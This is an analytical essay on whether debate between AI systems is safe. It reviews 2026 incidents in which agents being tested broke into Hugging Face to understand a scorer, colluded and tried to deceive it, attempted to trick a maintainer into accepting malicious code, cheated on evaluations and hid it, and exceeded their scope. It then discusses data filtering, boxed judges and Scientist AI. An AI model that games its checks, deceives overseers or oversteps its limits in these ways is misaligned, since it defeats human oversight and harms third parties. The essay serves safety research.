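In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research study the episode at its offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack despite recognising that it was out of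 scope. The researchers write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would decide whether the agents had passed.

Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had cheated, so they spent days trying to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never put such a check in place. Debate also gives a system a strong interest in how its judge decides, so the agents' motive to deceive a judge is more relevant to debate than simple theft would have been.

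Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to get past an automated check and did not appear to have any larger goal. In Bensinger's terms, they considered a very wide range of actions, but their only goal was to pass the check, a combination his list leaves out.

The evidence about the agents' motives has limits. The investigators had six days on site and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI systems to read them, and they describe those systems as often unreliable. They also inferred motives partly from the agents' written reasoning, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in separate tests that models often cheat without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

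AISI had an incident of its own later that month. It was running seven models on a new simulated network for cybersecurity tests and on an existing one, to compare the two networks, and had given the models internet access so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent used deception to try to get the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

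Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the remaining two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models took none in 44 runs. The 19 actions were not independent, because most came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

AISI concluded that the agent did these things to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and the deception arose as a by-product. This is close to what Byrnes first predicted for debaters that plan, except that the agents used the access they already had and did not try to break out of the environment that confined them.

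Newer models do not consistently behave better or worse. AISI later tested three OpenAI models on simulated targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the environment were in scope. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

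The rising percentages fit dxu's view that more capable systems consider more kinds of plan, but they count completed attacks, so they reflect both willingness and skill. If two models each attempted an attack in 40 per cent of runs, and one succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts and the other in 16 per cent, their totals would be about 29 and 6 per cent even though they were equally willing. AISI says that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often, not just more successfully, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. The comparison also does not include GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, a more proficient hacker.

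Astra behaved better in OpenAI's own tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, quotes another OpenAI result, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI had trained Astra to behave better and has a commercial interest in showing that this worked, but both sets of results may be right. Training may make a model keep to its limits in familiar work but not in a hard test of an unfamiliar kind. Both organisations also warn that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

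### When the honest route is closed

Difficulty seems to be a large part of the reason. In the Hugging Face episode, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually ones that OpenAI had unintentionally given an impossible task. In a number of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. In the formula, *h* was close to zero, so almost any other plan looked better. Difficulty cannot explain every case, since in some of AISI's runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

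METR ran into the same behaviour when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to complete long tasks. Its measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that the answer depended almost entirely on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
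| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. When it left out the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the model must have cheated in every attempt at those tasks that METR would otherwise have counted. A laboratory that measured its debaters' skill by their win rate would have a similar problem, because a debater that had found a way to interfere with the verdict would look like an exceptionally good arguer.

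Models also cheat in less extreme conditions. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations attempted it at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. When questioned afterwards, the models often failed to admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or expressly forbidden action to achieve the goal of the task, which also fairly describes a debater trying to win outside the debate.

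Debate regularly puts debaters in positions they can't win honestly. When two systems give different answers to a question, at least one is wrong, and if debate works as its inventors hoped, that side should expect to lose. A critic in training also has to attack solutions that turn out to be correct. If agents go outside a task's intended limits mainly when they can't succeed within them, debaters will often be in situations that prompt this behaviour. Irving and colleagues' rule that debaters choose their own answers helps somewhat, because a debater that recognises the true answer can adopt it.

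### None of these agents was a debater

The agents in these cases differed from debaters in several ways that made trouble more likely. They had tools, and in AISI's incident they had open internet access. Their developers' cyber classifiers, filters meant to block this kind of activity, were off in both of AISI's studies. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents in the incident how they could and could not use the internet. The agents' assigned work was hacking, so the forbidden actions closely resembled the permitted ones. Attacking a server would be a much bigger departure from the assigned task for a debater arguing about tax policy.

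Outside experts disagree about how significant such behaviour is. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, describes it as a version of the old problem of reward hacking, in flawed or deliberately permissive environments. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming in AI, puts more weight on the agents repeatedly choosing routes their operators had not authorised. He notes that developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this and that several have failed. He also says the science is too immature to show whether the behaviour is inevitable.

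If Mitchell's explanation is right, the cases are nearly irrelevant to a debater that has never been asked to hack anything. His explanation shows why the agents chose the methods they did, but it explains less well why they persisted when they knew they were out of scope. That persistence might carry over to debate, probably as a habit of treating the rules of a task as another obstacle to success. A model that acquired this habit as an agent would still have it in a debate, and developers now use the same general models for agent tasks and debates.

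Unlike debaters, the agents in the Hugging Face episode could all pass together, so they had reason to help one another. In a debate, one side's win is the other's loss, so an opponent with access to the right records could expose an attempt to interfere with the judge, and would win by doing so. That protection fails if both debaters can gain from the same interference. In the Hugging Face episode, some agents even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, according to Wijk and colleagues. Most of the agents came from one internal OpenAI model, so they were largely cooperating with copies of themselves. Shah had worried about this kind of cooperation in a debate between two copies of one network.

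There appears to be no published account of a debater trying to win by acting outside its debate. This is only slightly reassuring, because most debaters in published experiments could only produce text. The closest case is Google DeepMind's model, which learned to insert fake comments from the judge when it trained without an opponent. It had no tools and no access to the judge's computer, so it still acted only through text, but it had stopped relying on argument and started faking the verdict.

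## Whether dangerous skills can be kept out of a debater by design

A debater that had never learned to break into computers couldn't do it to win a debate, whatever habits its training had given it. General models usually learn arguing and hacking together, so developers who want one skill without the other would have to separate them on purpose. They could keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, make sure a debate ends before a takeover could benefit the debater, build a system that predicts instead of trying to win, or take away tools and train the model to refuse certain requests. The first approach tries to remove the capability, while the other three mainly change the system's inclinations or opportunities.

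### A model that never read about pathogens

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models that had read almost nothing about one dangerous subject. The team included Geoffrey Irving. They were mainly worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, and they chose biology related to biological weapons as the test case. The process went like this:

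1. A language model drew up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. A program searched the training data for those terms. About 92 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in.
3. A small classifier read the rest and estimated whether each one really dealt with the unwanted subject.
4. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered data.

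In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, about 8 per cent of the total. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used in training. The filtered models did as well as the others on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. On the biology questions, they scored near chance when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but those are easier to guess. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46 per cent on the original version of the test.

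The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on the missing subject. The filtering withstood 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training had withstood. That is only about 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion tokens in the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a large amount in absolute terms.

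*Unlearning* is meant to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Developers like being able to apply it to an existing model, but a few hundred steps of further training can usually undo it, and sometimes a few dozen are enough. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one of the more durable methods, circuit breaking, which trains a network to scramble its internal activity when it processes text on the forbidden subject.

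| Condition | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | Knows little | Knows little |
| After further training on harmless Wikipedia text | Still knows little | Knowledge soon returns |
| Given a passage that contains the answer | Answers well | Has trouble using the passage |
| Given the passage, after further training on the subject | Protection fails | Protection fails |

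The second row applies to debate because debate training is itself a long course of further training. If a developer suppressed a skill and then trained the model on thousands of debates, the skill might return even if the debates had nothing to do with it, and it would probably return sooner if it helped the model win. Filtering looks much safer, but the evidence comes from one subject and from small models that were not competitive with others of their size.

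Developers can also test whether an ability is missing or just hidden by trying to retrain the model. If the model still lacks the ability after people have tried hard to teach it, that is good evidence that the ability is missing. An ordinary exam can't show this, because a model may fail the exam and still recover the ability quickly when retrained.

### Why skills are harder to leave out than facts

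Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. To explain this, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, which don't require such knowledge.

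The abilities that worry people about debaters are mostly general skills rather than facts or tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues did not try to remove such skills, and their explanation gives little reason to think that filtering would remove them. A model learns to program from vast amounts of code, manuals and discussion, and to plan from histories, recipes, novels and proofs. It could learn how readers think from almost any text, since nearly every author writes with a reader in mind. A filter strict enough to remove these skills would leave very little to train on. It would also ruin the debater, which has to plan an argument and predict what the judge will find unclear.

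A developer could instead remove only specialised writing about intrusion, such as accounts of past break-ins and lists of known faults. The model would then program well but know little about how attackers work. Ren and colleagues measured cybersecurity with a test of knowledge, so filtering might considerably weaken the close link they found between it and general capability. Filtering might reduce practical skill much less, because a good programmer can often work out for herself how code could fail.

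The third row of the table is a particular problem for debate, because the filtered models used dangerous information well when they were given it. In a debate about whether a program is secure, the judge's question includes the program, and the opponent may quote a manual or explain a fault. A debater with a search tool could look up the rest. Developers could withhold such material from most debates and supply it only when a question requires it, much as O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company might open a restricted database to trusted users.

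Filtering therefore suits some debates better than others. A debater on history or tax policy doesn't need to know about viruses or network intrusion, so its developers could leave out both without making it much worse at debating. But a debater that checks code needs most of the knowledge that an intruder does.

A developer could also train a smaller model on selected outputs from a capable general model, a technique called distillation. If the selection contained only debates about medicine, the smaller model would see few examples of anything else. In a proof of concept cited by O'Brien and colleagues, Lee and colleagues distilled models on filtered data and found that the missing abilities were hard to restore. Those models had at most 500 million parameters, so it is unclear whether a distilled model could also be a strong debater.

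### Ending the debate before a takeover could pay

A debater with dangerous skills might gain nothing by using them if the debate always ended before a takeover could affect its reward. *The “AI Debate” Debate* (2020) opens with a proposal based on this idea, apparently by the AI researcher Michael Cohen.

Cohen began with a single chatbot that prints one word or digit on a screen at each step, after which an operator types a reply. A chatbot with a horizon of *N* chooses its words to get the best score from the operator's next *N* replies. If *N* is 1, the chatbot can't persuade the operator to run a program with one word, and a takeover next week would come too late to improve the only reply that affects its score.

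The same limit makes the chatbot useless, because an answer to a hard question takes many words, and with a horizon of 1 the chatbot has no reason to choose its first word so that the later ones will make sense. With a longer horizon, the chatbot gains from making a whole paragraph good, as the operator keeps pressing Enter until it is finished. But the chatbot could also use those steps to persuade the operator to run code that takes over the keyboard and types the remaining replies. Cohen thought this very likely at a long enough horizon.

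This is why Cohen's tiptoe approach lengthens the horizon slowly. If, hypothetically, a debater became useful at 40 steps and dangerous at 400, developers could work safely with horizons between the two. Cohen had only intuitions about the real figures. He said the length of a peer-review rebuttal had come to mind, but that it wasn't a great anchor.

A commenter objected that a single step can last a long time. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the programmers go on holiday before typing their next reply. Let *U* be the chatbot's expected score if they reply promptly and *V* its score if they are away for a month. It then chooses its output to maximise

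0.999*U* + 0.001*V*.

During that month, a powerful system might gain control of its own inputs. If a plan to do so raises *V* from 0 to 1 and lowers *U* by 0.0005, the chatbot gains 0.001 and loses about 0.0005, so it would prefer to include the plan even though it almost never benefits from it.

Cohen replied that the chatbot chooses which word to print, not which programs to run on its own computer. The commenter had pictured a chatbot that could print any amount of text, and agreed that one limited to a single word per turn was probably safe. The objection still matters for longer horizons, because limiting the number of replies doesn't limit how long the debate lasts. A developer could fix this by also ending each debate after a set number of minutes.

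Adding an opponent did not reassure Cohen much either. He compared two dangerous debaters to two basketball players shooting at the same hoop from opposite sides. Their shots may collide for a while, but if both keep trying, one will probably score.

### Locking in the judge

Cohen's preferred solution was to put the judge in a box. She sits in a sealed room with the screen, and the debate ends the moment she leaves. If a debater tricks her into going out to run some code, the code runs after the debate is settled, so it can't affect the debater's score. With an ordinary box, the AI's words reach a person who can immediately act in the outside world. With Cohen's box, that person can't act there until the reward is fixed. There is also no need to find a safe horizon, since the debate can last as long as the judge stays in the room.

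This would reduce debating skill only slightly on questions that a judge can settle from documents or by running programs inside the room. But she couldn't consult a colleague or wait for a laboratory result, which would rule out some of the most valuable debates. This might be easier if the judge were a model, because developers could run it on the same isolated computers and reset them after the verdict.

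Confining the judge to a room removes the reward for using her to reach the outside world. But a debater still gains by misleading her about the question, so she can still reach a wrong verdict, and people will act on it when she comes out. The room also has to contain the computers that run the debate. Otherwise a debater skilled at intrusion could break out through the software and change the record while she was still reading.

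The harder problem is that developers choose the reward but not what the system learns to pursue. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to different behaviour later. A debater rewarded only for verdicts given during the debate might learn to care about being believed, and still care about it after the debate ends. A general model may also bring aims from other training on tasks that lasted for hours, and training on short debates wouldn't necessarily remove them.

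In the thread, another participant objected that limiting a debater could leave it too weak to supervise a stronger system. Cohen replied that a wide range of designs was still possible, and sketched one in which an AI shows a person messages that help her with randomly chosen prediction tasks. The AI would be scored on how well she predicts what would have happened *without* the message, so it would gain by informing her but not by changing the world to fit its message.

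### A predictor with nothing to win

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design with a similar aim, called Scientist AI. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals for how people use the estimates.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" argues that a dangerous agent needs three things: intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Removing any one of them should prevent most ways of losing control. The paper's proposed design, Scientist AI, would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by reporting probabilities.

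It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the available data and gives more weight to those that fit well and are simple. An inference machine then answers a question by averaging over the theories:

probability of an answer = sum over theories of (weight of the theory × probability of the answer if the theory is true).

Suppose two theories disagree about whether a proposed action will cause serious harm. One has a weight of 0.7 and puts the chance of harm at 1 per cent, while the other has a weight of 0.3 and puts it at 40 per cent. The weighted average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 40 = 12.7 per cent. If people had decided to block anything above 5 per cent, a system that used the average would block the action, but one that used only the theory with the higher weight would allow it. Bengio and colleagues hope to use their system in this way as a guardrail on AI agents, as well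 as for research.

The training data would also present most human writing as somebody's claim. Given "a senator wrote that the bridge is safe", the system would learn that the senator wrote this, and would separately estimate whether the bridge is safe. This is meant to stop the system from imitating people's aims along with their sentences.

A Scientist AI could still know how to break into a computer, and might describe it very well if asked. A user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. The design is therefore meant to ensure that the system never tries to use the dangerous capabilities, as defined here, on its own initiative, but it doesn't remove them.

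### What has been proved about it

The 2025 paper was a research plan. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, added a mathematical argument. They require that training never reward a predictor for what its outputs bring about. They then ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor by accident, even with a guardrail that withholds risky answers. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm on many related questions in a coordinated way, and they argue that this pattern is very rare among predictors of similar accuracy. Their bound is

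chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*,

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies the share by at most a thousand, the chance is at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a hundred million, the bound would be one in ten, which is no comfort.

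These numbers are invented. Bengio and colleagues do not measure either quantity for a real system, but they give reasons to expect both to be small, and suggest testing whether anything the training process can detect also predicts danger. The theorem doesn't cover harm from a single honest mistake or from misuse. Bengio and colleagues also haven't built the full system. The 2026 paper specifies what the program that sorts claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't give a complete method for achieving it. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had tried the underlying techniques only on small, specialised theories.

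The rule about rewards also conflicts with debate. Debate training rewards a statement for winning the judge's vote, which is an effect on a person or a model. Bengio and colleagues object to training on human approval for the same reason. A Scientist AI therefore could not learn by competing in debates, though it might be useful in one. It could advise the judge on how likely each claim is, or take a role like the estimator's in prover-estimator debate. The theorem covers only one predictor at a time, so it does not apply to a debate between two.

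### Whether good questions need a goal

The most common objection to a system like this is that useful inquiry is active, since a researcher chooses experiments, looks things up and changes direction when something fails. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the general claim that complex real-world tasks require "autonomous optimization under uncertainty". Steven Byrnes's point that good research depends on choosing what to think about next is a version of this objection.

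The 2026 paper's reply is to separate the part that predicts from the part that acts. Ordinary code, following rules that people can inspect, would decide when to search a database or run a simulation, and the predictor would only supply probabilities. If a learned component chooses which tool to use, it should be judged by whether the prediction improves. Another component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate claims that might help settle a question, such as the outline of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true.

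This answers part of the objection, because a system can search hard for a helpful proof outline without preferring any state of the world outside the proof. Searching for ideas therefore need not involve seeking power. But the finished system, including the code around the predictor, may still be an agent, and Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such agents to later work. Their reply also assumes that readable code can direct research about as well as a system that learned to do so by trial and error. AI companies have made much of their recent progress by training models on the results of the models' own actions, which the predictor's training rules out.

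Developers would also need to check that a finished predictor had no goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* defines agency by behaviour, as consistently steering events towards a target despite obstacles. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, either from behaviour or from a system's internal workings. The 2026 theorem partly avoids this problem because it defines a dangerous predictor by the harm that using it would cause, rather than by whether it has a goal. That definition is better for safety, but developers cannot wait for the harm to find out whether a predictor meets it.

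### Refusals and missing tools

The easiest approach leaves the model's training data and main purpose unchanged. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, run filters that block certain inputs and outputs, and withhold tools. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, declines advanced cybersecurity tasks.

A model that declines a task may still be able to do it. Astra carried out attacks in AISI's simulated tests when OpenAI's cyber filters were switched off. In an earlier study quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, Jain and colleagues concluded that further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them. That is consistent with how quickly suppressed knowledge comes back.

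A refusal can still be a good defence against *misuse*, where a person wants to do harm and needs the model's help. If the model refuses, that person has to find another way to get help or give up. Even imperfect refusals are worth having, because each one slows an attacker down and may alert the company.

A debater that means harm already has the skill and doesn't have to ask anyone for help. Suppose it works out during a debate that it could alter the record of the verdict. No user has asked for this, so there is no request to refuse. Refusal training may have made it more reluctant to attack computers in general, which would help, but then safety depends on its disposition again. That reluctance may not extend to its own plans, because the training rewarded it for refusing people's requests.

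Filters that read everything a model writes offer somewhat more protection, because they apply no matter who had the idea. They can block harmful text before it reaches the judge. They help less if they miss a subtle attempt to cause harm or if the debater acts through a tool they don't cover.

Withholding tools limits opportunity in the same way, although a debater without tools can still influence its judge. When a debate needs tools, developers can reduce the risk by letting debaters run code only on an isolated machine and wiping it after each debate. This preserves much of the benefit of tools in debates about software.

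Refusals can also damage the debate. Suppose Alice claims that a program is secure, and Bob has found a serious fault but, to protect the public, refuses to explain how to exploit it. Without that explanation, the judge sees only a confident claim and a vague objection, and sides with Alice. The developer could lift the restriction for supervised debates, as companies already do for some trusted customers, but then the debater would have its full abilities in the setting where its conduct matters most.

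### What a developer would have to give up

Developers are most likely to accept a safeguard that leaves their main product intact. Filtering hazardous biology out of training data does this, and O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading companies say they filter their data for harmful content, though without giving details. Refusals do too, since a company can relax them for chosen customers. Keeping debates short has little effect on the product, because the limit applies only while the model is debating.

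Removing skill at programming or long-term planning from a commercial model would remove much of what customers pay for, so a company that wanted a debater without those skills would need a separate model. Even if nobody would buy that model, the company might keep it to check its other models. There would be less pressure to turn an internal tool into an agent, although a debater that can run experiments will still tend to argue better.

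The cost of a second model also falls quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three. Together these make training to a fixed standard about 4.5 times cheaper each year, so a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $50 million in two years. Cost alone is therefore unlikely to rule out a specialised debater somewhat behind the leading models, though the debater would still have to be good enough to judge or criticise them.

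Scientist AI requires developers to give up more, because its long-term version must be trained from scratch and without reinforcement learning on results. Bengio and colleagues also propose a short-term version, a guardrail that developers would make by further training an existing leading model. This would be much cheaper, but the guardrail would start with the existing model's skills and tendencies. The researchers expect competition between companies and countries to keep favouring agents, and see global coordination as the only solution.

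In Google DeepMind's kind of debate training, one debater, Alice, is also the model that the training is meant to improve, so even a developer with a separate debater could not use it for both sides. If a company wants to use debate to train its best general agent, that agent has to take part with all its skills. The company could give Bob's role to a specialised critic with no knowledge of intrusion, and the judge's role to a predictor without goals. Bob would then need separate training to keep up with Alice. These choices would make Bob and the judge less dangerous, but Alice would still be as capable of escaping as before the debate.
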